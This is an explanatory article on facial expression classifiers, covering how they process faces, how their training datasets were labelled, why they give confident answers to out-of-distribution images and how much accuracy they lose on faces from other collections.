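# Facial expression classifiers on unfamiliar inputs: failures outside the training distribution and loss of accuracy through repeated exposure

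## What does an expression classifier do, and when is an image outside its training distribution?

An expression classifier is a computer model that takes an image of a face and returns one label from a fixed list, usually of seven: neutral, happy, sad, surprised, afraid, disgusted and angry. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled photographs rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its labels are correct. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a review by Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), lists driver monitoring, health care, teaching, advertising, surveillance and lie detection among the applications.

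Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. A heavily painted face may be OOD, and so may the front of a car whose headlamps look like eyes. The classifier still gives such an image one of its labels. Both the error rate on these images and any loss of accuracy on ordinary faces after repeated exposure to them depend on how the model works, which images its developers trained it on and whether anyone updates it after release.

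### From photograph to label

In a party snapshot of a woman smiling, off-centre and with her head tilted, a face detector first finds her face and draws a box around it. The Viola–Jones detector, which matches hand-designed patterns of light and dark, was the standard tool before deep learning. Georgiou and colleagues report that the default for internet photographs is now MTCNN, a chain of three small networks that also marks five landmark points on the face. The program uses such points to turn the face upright, then crops the picture to the face and resizes it. Detection removes the background, and alignment reduces the influence of lighting, face size and rotation, according to *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026).

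Small choices in preparing the image affect the result. In *Faces or Models?*, a single-author preprint on five publicly released classifiers, Wang (2026) used the eye positions to level each face, then cropped it to a square and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. Wang left no margin around the face because some of the classifiers had been trained on tightly cropped images and lost accuracy quickly when the crop was looser, even though the face and its expression were the same.

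What reaches the network is a grid of brightness values. In the network that Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, built at Microsoft, the grid is 64 by 64 and grey. A convolutional layer slides a small window over it, here 3 by 3. At each position the layer multiplies the nine brightness values under the window by nine weights and adds up the products:

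output(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), with a and b running from −1 to 1

Suppose the top three weights are −1, the middle three 0 and the bottom three +1. The sum is zero over an even patch of cheek, but 3 × 200 − 3 × 40 = 480 where a dark lip (brightness 40) sits above bright teeth (brightness 200). The output is a map of where something dark lies above something bright. The first layer of the Microsoft network has 64 such windows, each with its own weights, and so produces 64 maps. Later layers run the same operation on the maps, so their outputs can respond to combinations of edges, such as the corner of a mouth or the creases beside an eye. A pooling step between groups of layers keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes exact position matter less.

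After ten convolutional layers, two further layers of 1,024 units each combine everything, and a final one produces a raw score z for each of eight labels (the usual seven plus contempt). A function called softmax turns the raw scores into shares:

q(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with j running over all the labels

If happy scores 5, neutral 2, surprised 1 and the other five labels 0, happy gets a share of 0.91 and neutral 0.05. The program reports the label with the largest share. Many newer classifiers replace convolution with a transformer, which relates every patch of the image to every other patch, but they can also end in one score per label.

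### Training and test accuracy

The weights start out random or come from a network already trained on another task. For each training photograph, the procedure computes a loss, in the simplest case −ln q, where q is the share the classifier assigns to the label that the dataset gives as correct. A share of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09, and a share of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times.

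Training accuracy is the percentage of training photographs for which the model's top label matches the dataset's label. It overstates how well the model handles new photographs, because a large network can memorise its examples. Developers therefore hold some photographs back and report accuracy on those. This is called test accuracy, or validation accuracy if they also use the held-out photographs to make design choices. In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) trained a common network, ResNet-50, for 50 passes over about 288,000 faces. Its accuracy on held-out faces peaked at 59.25% and had dropped to 53.15% by the end, the usual sign that a network is fitting quirks of its training images.

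The held-out photographs nearly always come from the same collection as the training photographs, so test accuracy estimates how well the classifier will do on more pictures of the same kind. In the worst case in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell by about half when the faces came from another dataset.

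### Where the faces and the labels come from

Most of the published research relies on a few collections of internet photographs. Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built one of them, FER2013, for a machine-learning contest described in *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013). They combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age and ethnicity, entered the nearly 600 resulting queries into Google's image search and kept the first 1,000 results for each. The search term supplied each image's initial label. Software then found the faces, and people removed wrongly labelled images and corrected the crops. The finished dataset has 35,887 greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels, including 8,989 happy faces but only 547 disgusted ones.

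FERPlus relabels the same images. Barsoum and colleagues asked ten crowd workers to choose one emotion for each face and treated the majority choice as the right answer. Smaller panels would have reached the same answer for 46% of the images with three workers, about 67% with five and more than 80% with seven. One or two people's choices evidently don't reliably predict what a larger group would choose.

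RAF-DB takes its 29,672 photographs from Flickr. For *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, Li, Deng and Du (2017) gave 315 university students and staff an hour of instruction and collected about 40 labels per image. They used a statistical procedure to estimate each annotator's reliability and discount the unreliable ones. Most researchers use a subset of 15,339 images, just over half the collection, which includes an image only if exactly one of the seven labels drew more than an average share of the votes.

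AffectNet is by far the largest of these datasets. To build it, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) sent 1,250 queries in six languages to three search engines and gathered more than a million faces. Twelve annotators hired at the University of Denver labelled about 450,000 of these, with one annotator per image. Their labels show that search terms are unreliable labels for expressions. The annotators labelled only 12.2% of the images returned for anger queries as angry, and only 4% of those returned for fear queries as afraid.

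To check consistency, Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators independently label 36,000 of the images. They agreed on 60.7% of the images overall, 79.6% of happy faces and 50.8% of neutral ones, and mixed up fear and surprise in about one case in seven. Kim and Wallraven later picked 800 AffectNet images that looked confusing, 100 for each of eight labels, and showed them to 13 new people. Of the 10,400 votes, 83.25% contradicted the original label. (Their discussion gives the matching share as 13%, which is inconsistent with their own counts.) Random guessing among eight equally common labels would match 12.5% of the time, so the original labels for these faces were almost no help in predicting other people's votes. Because the images were chosen to be hard, the figure does not apply to AffectNet as a whole.

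### What "accuracy" measures

The people in these photographs were not asked how they felt, so an expression classifier's accuracy means its agreement with annotators. For the studio portraits that Wang used, it means agreement with the expression that the photographer requested.

In the FER2013 contest, the winning network scored 71.2%, while Goodfellow and colleagues put human accuracy on the dataset at about 65%, give or take five points. The network was better than people at reproducing the dataset's labels, but that isn't evidence that it was better at recognising moods. Where the two annotators of AffectNet's original test set disagreed, Mollahosseini and colleagues used the label that matched the search query, if either did, and otherwise chose one of the two at random, a choice no classifier could reliably predict.

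Scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. In the published figures that Wang collects, one design, QCS, reaches 92.5% on RAF-DB and 67.9% on the seven-label version of AffectNet. Part of that gap probably comes from the labels, since RAF-DB's standard subset leaves out faces on which its many annotators were divided, while most AffectNet images were each labeled by one person.

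A deeper objection is that an expression may not show what a person feels. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the psychological evidence on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They argue that anger can be read from a scowl only if people reliably scowl when angry and scowl mostly when angry, across cultures and situations. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also express anger in many other ways and scowl when concentrating or confused. They add that many classic experiments asked people to match faces to a short list of emotion words, which raises agreement.

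To illustrate specificity with invented numbers, suppose people scowl during 30% of their angry moments and 5% of all others, and are angry 5% of the time. Scowls with anger would then make up 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 of all moments, and scowls without it 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Fewer than one scowl in four would occur with anger, even though people would be six times as likely to scowl when angry.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Mapping the Passions*. They argue that testing six emotions, each with one standard face, does not test what faces can convey. They count dozens of distinguishable emotions, which people express in blends and with voice and posture as well as the face. Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues (2021) then analysed six million videos from 144 countries in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*.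 They found that particular expressions tended to occur on particular kinds of occasion, such as weddings or sports, and that about 70% of this pattern held across twelve world regions. The study's scale is impressive, but a neural network trained on human ratings labelled the expressions, and an occasion only roughly indicates what a person feels.

Neither side of this debate gives much support to the claim that a seven-label classifier reads emotions. Barrett and colleagues doubt that feelings can be inferred from faces, and their critics reject the short list of emotions on which the classifier depends. It is still defensible to claim that the classifier predicts which word an annotator would choose for a face. Georgiou and colleagues also distinguish recognizing a displayed expression from inferring a person's hidden state.

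### Intent classifiers and the AI Act

Developers of intent classifiers claim that their systems can infer from a face or body what a person means to do, such as deceive an official or attack somebody. Their labelling problem is worse than AffectNet's, because annotators can say what a face looks like to them but can't see a person's plans in a photograph. One way round this is to film volunteers who lie on instruction, as the EU-funded iBorderCtrl project did for a border-control lie detector between 2016 and 2019. A model trained on such films may learn how people act when a researcher asks them to pretend. Good test results on expression labels are no evidence that a system can infer intent.

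European law nevertheless covers both with one definition. Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data, which includes facial images. Recital 18 excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. It also excludes detecting pain or fatigue. Software that reports "smiling" may therefore fall outside the definition, while software with identical weights that reports "happy" falls within it.

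### Two ways for an image to fall outside

A training distribution is, roughly, the range of images that the collection procedure would produce if it ran forever. That procedure includes the search terms, the face detector, the crop, and the annotators' rejection of images they considered unusable. An image is out of distribution (OOD) relative to that procedure. Mollahosseini and colleagues ran a commercial face-analysis service over 50,000 AffectNet images, and it detected eye make-up on 51% of the faces and lip make-up on 41%. Everyday make-up is therefore well inside AffectNet's range, but full face paint is not.

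Surveys of robustness such as *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the images look different but the same labels still apply. If the woman from the party has her face painted as a tiger and keeps smiling, "happy" is still the right label. With x for the image and y for the label, P(x) has changed but P(y | x) has not. The stripes, though, add strong dark-to-bright edges across her cheeks, where the training faces had few, and every later layer receives those edges along with the ones from her mouth. Accuracy is still a sensible measure because each image has a correct label.

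In semantic shift, none of the model's labels correctly applies. A car front may look happy or angry but is neither, so the only good outcome is for the system to decline to answer, and counting correct labels makes no sense. A face detector will often reject a car front before it reaches the classifier, but detectors make mistakes. AffectNet's annotators put 88,895 images, close to a fifth of everything they labelled, into a "Non-face" category that covers failed detections, watermarks, drawings and badly distorted faces. The category also includes any face that is "painted". Mollahosseini and colleagues probably meant portraits, but an annotator could also have applied the word to face paint, in which case AffectNet would have lost some faces that could have taught a model to cope with it.

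Classifiers are rarely trained on images like these as examples to refuse. FERPlus annotators could choose "Unknown" or "Not a Face" as well as the emotions, and *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) follows a common practice in excluding every image for which one of those two labels won the vote. Kim and Wallraven likewise trained only on AffectNet's eight expression labels. *VAD-Net* (2025) notes that some images without a face remained in the original FER2013 after the human check. These images have emotion labels, so a network trained on the uncleaned set learns, in a few cases, to assign an emotion to an image with no face.

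Semantic shift can occur in an ordinary picture. AffectNet's annotators placed 35,322 faces under "None", for people who looked bored, sleepy, ashamed or focused, or had some other expression outside the list. A bored face has no correct label in a seven-label model, even if the person is well lit and facing the camera. The boundary between listed and unlisted expressions is also unclear. When one annotator chose "None", the other did so only 9.6% of the time and most often chose "neutral".

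### Unfamiliar images, altered images and altered models

People use words like "fooled", "confused" and "degraded" almost interchangeably for classifiers that go wrong, and the words cover three different events.

An unfamiliar input is unlike the training images, whether or not anyone intended it to be. The tiger-painted woman, for example, only wanted to look like a tiger. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model misclassify it. An attacker with access to the weights can compute which small changes to the pixels will move the scores most, so the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. An image can be both unfamiliar and adversarial, as when someone designs face paint to defeat a particular classifier.

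In either case the harm is limited to that image if the model is frozen, meaning that its weights and internal statistics stay as they were at release. Even if it mislabels ten thousand painted faces, it will give the next ordinary smile the same scores as it would have before. The model changes only if someone retrains it on the images it has received or the system updates itself while in use. Gupta and Passerone draw a similar distinction between evasion attacks, which present a finished model with a deceptive image, and poisoning attacks, which insert bad examples into the data from which a model learns.

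When a classifier starts to perform badly, the operator can find out whether the model or its input images have changed by rerunning the model on a few hundred ordinary labelled faces stored at release. If the scores on these faces are identical to those at release, the model has not changed and the camera is now delivering different images. If the scores differ, something has altered the model.

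## Why does the classifier give confident answers to unfamiliar images?

A frozen classifier runs the same computation on the front of a car as on a smile. Softmax divides a total of 100% among the model's labels, so the classifier always returns one of them. Its confidence is the share assigned to that label, which is often high on unfamiliar images. The confidence depends on how far apart the raw scores are, and on which details of the image push them apart.

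### Softmax has no share for "none of these"

The softmax formula divides the exponential of each label's raw score by the sum of the exponentials for all seven labels, so the seven probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves no probability for anything other than the known expressions, such as "not a face" or "unknown". The highest probability is always at least 1/7, or about 14%, and it is that low only when all seven scores are equal.

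The overall level of the scores also has no effect on the softmax output. Adding the same number to all seven scores multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. A photograph that scores 2 for happy and 0 for everything else therefore gets the same shares as one that scores −8 for happy and −10 for everything else.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, and the effect of a gap grows quickly with its size. With one score at 2 and six at 0, the top label gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 6), or about 55%. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number keeps the same top label but changes its probability. Doubling them raises it to 54.6 / (54.6 + 6), or about 90%, and tripling them raises it to 403.4 / (403.4 + 6), or about 98.5%.

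Training tends to widen the gaps between the scores. The loss on a correctly labelled photograph is −ln q, where q is the share given to the correct label. This loss is about 0.6 at a share of 55%, 0.1 at 90% and 0.015 at 98.5%, so a network that already picks the right label can still lower its loss by making its scores larger. Developers also seldom train on pictures that should get no label, so the network isn't trained to give equal shares to a picture of a car front.

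### The high-confidence theorem

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks that use ReLU become almost certain of some label if the input is extreme enough. ReLU is an operation between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

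Apart from ReLU and pooling, the layers of such a network only compute weighted sums. Once an image has determined which ReLU outputs are zero and which value wins each pooling step, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per label:

z(k) = v(k) · x + a(k)

Here x is the list of pixel values, v(k) is a list of weights and a(k) is a constant. A different image may set different units to zero and so produce different weights. The space of all possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions, each with one set of weights.

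Now multiply every pixel value of an image by a number α and let α grow. The inputs αx lie along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it, and since there are only finitely many, the line must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, the gap between two labels is

z(k) − z(j) = α · [v(k) − v(j)] · x + a(k) − a(j)

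The first term grows in proportion to α while the constants stay the same, so doubling α roughly doubles the gaps between scores, as in the example with seven scores. As α keeps growing, the top share approaches 100%.

The theorem applies only to networks built from weighted sums, pooling, and ReLU or closely related functions. It does not cover transformers, because they also multiply image-dependent quantities by one another. No two labels may have identical weights within a region, because the gap between their scores would then never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement. The result holds for almost every starting image, except in cases of exact ties. Pixel values must also be free to grow without limit.

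Real images break the last condition because no pixel can be brighter than white, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph of a painted face has the same range of brightness as the training photographs, so it isn't "far away" in the theorem's sense, however odd it looks. The theorem also doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high.

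Hein and colleagues tested how far the effect holds for valid images, using networks trained on digits and small object photographs rather than faces. They scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of the noise images a confidence above 95%. Few cameras would produce images like those scaled by 8.1, because the correction then sets about seven in eight pixel values to the maximum.

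Their results on ordinary pictures from other datasets are a better guide to everyday use. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on test images from its own dataset, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, where none of its ten labels applied, and 73.8% on classrooms. The digit network averaged 99.1% on digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters and 49.2% on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed well above the 10% each label would get if all ten were rated equally likely.

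In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score depends on the distance to stored training examples and falls to zero far from all of them, so the shares become equal. Hein and colleagues also retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give equal shares on noise, with no loss of accuracy on its own task. This made the network less confident on some unfamiliar photographs but not others. Its average confidence dropped to 26.3% on house numbers, but on classrooms it was 74.5%, slightly higher than before.

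### Cues that usually go with an expression

For realistic images, a better explanation is that an unfamiliar picture may contain something that raised an expression's score in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that learns to recognize cows from photographs taken in pastures and then fails to recognize cows at the beach.

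A classifier could plausibly use visible teeth as a shortcut for recognizing happiness. For *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) had one annotator mark whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of seven labels. Teeth were visible in 378 of the happy faces and 112 of the neutral ones. A rule that labeled faces "happy" if teeth were visible and "neutral" otherwise would be right on 766 of those 1,000 faces. Training reinforces any weights that detect such a pattern, even if they ignore the rest of the smile.

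Tsangko and colleagues then tested a vision transformer trained for expression recognition. They measured its average recall, which is the percentage of each label's images that it classified correctly, averaged over the labels. This was 46% when teeth were visible and 39% when they weren't. The difference is consistent with the model relying on teeth but doesn't establish that it does. Faces with visible teeth may have stronger expressions, and teeth are a real part of many smiles. A cleaner test would compare versions of the same photograph that differ only in whether teeth are visible.

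A cue can be enough to produce a label even when the expression is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that visible teeth add 3 to the happy score, raised cheeks and narrowed eyes add another 3, and the other six expressions score 0. A full smile scores 6, which gives "happy" a probability of 98.5%. A man who bares his teeth while lifting a heavy box scores 3, which still gives "happy" 77%. The missing cheek and eye movements lower the score, but they don't count against "happy" unless the training photographs included enough bared teeth without smiles. A painted grin or a car's grille might have a pattern of light and dark similar to that of bared teeth.

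Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) measured this kind of error on open-mouthed faces in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* They tested five AffectNet-trained expression classifiers on photographs of children, including 1,192 from a collection called CAFE. Across the five models, accuracy on CAFE averaged 69% for closed mouths and 46% for open ones. Part of that difference comes from the mix of expressions in the two groups, but a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points remained when they compared only expressions found in both. When the classifiers were wrong about an open-mouthed face, their answer was "surprised" 65% of the time.

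The models mistakenly answered "surprised" more often when a child's jaw had dropped further, while parted lips had a much weaker association with that answer. Hallmen and colleagues used software to estimate jaw drop and sorted the photographs into thirds. On average, 7% of the models answered "surprised" for photographs in the third with the least jaw drop, 21% in the middle third and 51% in the third with the most. Human coders did not check the jaw measurements, but a second program gave almost the same correlation. Some of the confusion may come from the training labels, since AffectNet's annotators often mixed up fear and surprise.

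Hallmen and colleagues also located much of the problem in the last layer. They left the rest of each network unchanged and fitted a new final layer to photographs of some of the CAFE children. Accuracy on the other CAFE children rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. The earlier layers evidently encoded details that distinguish a frightened open mouth from a surprised one, but the original final layer weighted them wrongly for children. However, final layers refitted on three collections of child photographs improved accuracy on a fourth only slightly or not at all, and made two of the models worse. The new weights may partly reflect quirks of the photographs used to fit them.

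### Which parts of the picture matter

Researchers can look for shortcuts by covering part of a face and checking whether the label changes. For the network in *Deep-Emotion* (2019), the area around the mouth mattered most for happiness and fear, while a neutral label depended on nearly the whole face. Another method traces a score back through the network to produce a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to it. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) averaged these heatmaps over many expression networks. The mouth mattered most for happiness, the mouth and chin for fear, and the eyes and the area around the mouth for surprise.

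The heatmaps broadly match where people would look, but they don't show what the network responds to within a region. A network that recognises the shape of a smile would produce a map centred on the mouth, but so would one that recognises only a bright strip between two dark strips.

Networks trained on a related task, detecting single facial movements, drew on much more of the picture. *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) measured how much of the positive evidence for a correctly detected movement came from a box around the relevant part of the face. The share was usually about half or less, and for a dropped jaw the average ranged from 20% to 49% across three datasets. Evidence from outside the box may still be valid, because a dropped jaw also stretches the cheeks.

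Classifiers that detect facial movements can also use a person's identity as a shortcut. The BP4D dataset shows only 41 people, and *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding* (2024) found that a standard network learned to tell them apart. That network's best F1 score, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 65.45%, reached after three passes over the data. A version penalised for encoding identity reached 66.66% after fifteen passes. The standard network learned the shortcut quickly and scored only slightly lower, so a developer watching only the test score could easily have missed the problem.

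Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, also tend to rely more on texture than on shape, a finding that *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reviews. If expression networks share this tendency, the stripes on a face painted like a tiger could affect their answers more than a person's. However, the evidence comes from object recognition and may not apply to tightly cropped faces.

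### How well does confidence match accuracy?

High confidence is not a fault in itself. A classifier that is 90% confident on a group of faces and right on 90% of them is well calibrated. The usual summary of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions:

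ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the total number of predictions, and n(b), acc(b) and conf(b) are the count, accuracy and average confidence in bin b. Suppose a model labels 600 faces with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. A program that guessed at random among seven equally common labels, and reported one-seventh confidence each time, would have an ECE near zero, so a low ECE does not imply that a model is useful.

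In *FER-C*, Neo and Chen (2023) built a benchmark to measure how calibration changes on degraded pictures of faces. They applied 17 synthetic corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, altered contrast and compression, to test images from AffectNet, RAF-DB and the video-frame dataset AffWild. Each corruption had five levels of severity, giving 85 altered versions of each image. They trained five expression classifiers on clean images only and repeated each run three times.

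Neo and Chen argue that a badly degraded frown should no longer count as angry with complete certainty. They therefore replaced the single label of each corrupted image with a spread over all K labels:

new label = (1 − α) · old label + α/K, with α = (1 − 1/K) · (1 − v)²

The visibility v is 1 for an untouched image and falls towards 0 as the corruption changes more of the pixel values. With eight labels and a visibility of one half, a label that began at 100% drops to about 81%. For AffectNet and AffWild, the original labels already gave some weight to neighbouring emotions. Five specialists labelled a sample of the images by hand, and their answers were generally closer to the softened labels than to the original ones.

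The table gives percentages averaged over the five classifiers, calculated from Neo and Chen's results. "Adjusted" models were retrained with a loss intended to improve calibration.

| Dataset | F1, clean | F1, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | ECE, corrupted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 57.4 | 52.8 | 7.6 | 14.8 | 9.8 |
| RAF-DB | 74.5 | 65.4 | 11.0 | 23.2 | 13.9 |
| AffWild | 22.6 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 12.2 |

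On AffectNet and RAF-DB, corruption roughly doubled the calibration error. The ECE of the one transformer among the five networks also rose, from 3.6 to 11.3 on AffectNet and from 13.8 to 24.2 on RAF-DB, although the high-confidence theorem does not cover that network. On AffWild, the error was already very large on clean frames. Neo and Chen had split that dataset by person, so nobody in the test set appeared in the training set, and the training frames came from only about 200 people. The networks may have learned those individuals too closely, much as the movement detector did on BP4D.

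The effect of the adjusted loss suggests that the classifiers are overconfident, although ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The loss gives less weight to photographs that the model already labels confidently and penalises any gap of more than 10 between the top score and another. It reduced ECE on corrupted images for all five classifiers on all three datasets, and F1 changed little in most cases.

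All of FER-C's corruptions are covariate shifts, and none adds makeup, a mask or a different object. On images of car fronts, no answer would be correct, so accuracy would be zero in every bin and the ECE would equal the average confidence, which is at least 14% for a seven-label classifier.

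## How much accuracy is lost on faces from a different source?

Neo and Chen used software to add blur, noise and snow to their test photographs. A classifier in use is more likely to receive clear photographs of ordinary faces from a different source, with different people, cameras and annotators. Researchers simulate this with a cross-dataset test, in which they train a model on one collection of faces, freeze it and test it on another collection that uses the same labels.

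To get baselines for a study of models that update themselves in use, Turnbull and colleagues trained a separate model on each of AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus, and tested each model on all three. They first dropped the contempt category, so that the collections shared the usual seven labels, and cut AffectNet to about 37,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on FERPlus |
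|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 66.17 | 72.16 | 58.79 |
| RAF-DB | 49.49 | 92.87 | 74.54 |
| FERPlus | 41.83 | 80.96 | 85.15 |

The RAF-DB model correctly classifies 93% of the faces from its own collection but fewer than half of AffectNet's. The FERPlus model falls from 85% to 42% on AffectNet but loses only 4 points on RAF-DB, and the AffectNet model does 6 points better on RAF-DB than on its own test set. Some test sets are evidently easier than others, so comparing models within a column is fairer because the test images stay the same. In each column, the model trained on that collection does best, and the others trail it by 11 to 26 points, with an average of 18.

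The network is a transformer with 303 million weights, so the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Turnbull and colleagues also started from a network that its developers had penalised for encoding identity, which should have removed one of the known shortcuts.

To measure how alike the collections are, they used a network trained on general object photographs to turn each face into a list of numbers. They compared the lists with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

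MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are faces from one collection, y and y′ are faces from the other, and k is near 1 for two similar lists and near 0 for two very different ones. If faces resemble those in the other collection as much as those in their own, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. The similarity scores that Turnbull and colleagues report convert to an MMD of 0.064 for RAF-DB and FERPlus, 0.089 for RAF-DB and AffectNet, and 0.104 for FERPlus and AffectNet. Accuracy, averaged over both directions, falls as the MMD rises, from 78% for the closest pair to 61% for the middle one and 50% for the most distant.

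Three pairs are too few to establish a rule. The MMD is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why a model trained on AffectNet scores 72% on RAF-DB while one trained on RAF-DB scores 49% on AffectNet. Much of that difference probably comes from the labels.

### Separating the new faces from the noisy labels

Two annotators labelling the same AffectNet image agreed only 60.7% of the time, so any model's predictions will differ from many of AffectNet's labels, however well it handles unfamiliar faces. The score of the model trained on AffectNet roughly shows how high a score is possible on this dataset.

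The FERPlus model's accuracy falls from 85.15% on FERPlus to 41.83% on AffectNet, a loss of 43.3 points. Even the model trained on AffectNet reaches only 66.17% there, which is 19.0 points below the FERPlus model's score on FERPlus. That leaves 24.3 points that AffectNet's general difficulty does not explain. The same calculation splits the RAF-DB model's loss of 43.4 points into 26.7 for difficulty and 16.7 for the change of source.

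This split is approximate. The 66.17% is one model's score rather than a true ceiling, and besides having familiar images, that model could learn its annotators' habits. If, for example, AffectNet's annotators call a slightly downturned mouth sad and FERPlus's annotators call it neutral, the FERPlus model would lose points on AffectNet for following the rule it learned, even if the photographs closely resemble its training images. The split counts those points as part of the 24.

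The mix of expressions also differs between datasets. Castrillón-Santana, Freire-Obregón and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy* that AffectNet's test set has equal numbers of each expression and FERPlus's does not. They tested PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, and one version got 70% of the FERPlus test images right. When they averaged the accuracy for each expression instead, the same answers scored 44%. A model like this would lose accuracy on a balanced test set even if it recognised every expression as well as before.

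Random errors in the labels have the opposite effect and make the change of source look smaller than it is. Suppose a share n of the test labels is random, and a model is right on a share a of the properly labelled faces. It will then score about

(1 − n) · a + n/7

because a random label matches one answer in seven. The n/7 is the same for every model, so the measured gap between two models is only (1 − n) times their gap on properly labelled faces. If n were 30%, an invented figure, the 24 measured points would correspond to about 35.

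### Other networks and more collections

Other networks lose similar amounts of accuracy. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, retrained three published designs on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, a collection of 91,793 images. The POSTER++ design, trained on RAF-DB, scored 92% on that dataset and 49% on AffectNet, within a point of Turnbull and colleagues' results for the same pair of datasets. The lowest score was 37%, from a design called DAN, which was trained on RAF-DB and tested on ExpW. It had scored 76% on RAF-DB.

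POSTER++ averaged 77% accuracy on the collections it was trained on and 58% on the others. DMUE, the third design, averaged 69% and 53%, and DAN averaged 66% and 50%. The best design on familiar collections was also the best on unfamiliar ones, so the usual benchmark scores are of some use in predicting performance elsewhere, but all three designs lost between 16 and 19 points.

Some of the failures were also less visible in the accuracy figures, because happy and neutral faces dominate all three training collections. When Jamróz and colleagues trained POSTER++ on ExpW and tested it on RAF-DB, it reached 77% accuracy, but its F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each expression, was only 0.59. The same model labelled too many AffectNet faces neutral, which the researchers attribute to the many neutral faces in ExpW.

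Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021), in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on each of twelve facial expression collections and tested it on the other eleven. Six of the collections were recorded in laboratories and six were gathered from the internet and films. Accuracy averaged 76.4% when the training and test faces came from the same collection and 42.0% when they came from different ones. Random guessing would score 14.3%.

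That loss of 34 points is nearly twice the average in Turnbull and colleagues' table, partly because several of the twelve collections are tiny. JAFFE, which shows ten Japanese women, supplied only 170 training images, and the model trained on it averaged 28% accuracy on the other collections. The model trained on AffectNet's 227,120 images averaged 64%. Across all of Suresh and colleagues' results, a training set ten times larger was associated with accuracy 10.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 11.7).

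They also trained on eleven collections at once and tested on the twelfth. Average accuracy rose to 65.6%, which is 10.8 points below the average for models trained and tested on the same collection. JAFFE and GEMEP, a set of acted portrayals, account for most of that gap. The pooled models fell 39 and 48 points short on them, but their test sets contain only 22 and 27 images. Over the other ten collections, the average shortfall is about 4 points. Some of the single-collection models were weak, which makes this shortfall look smaller. For example, SFEW, a set of film stills, provides only 743 training images, and the pooled model beat the one trained on SFEW by 9 points.

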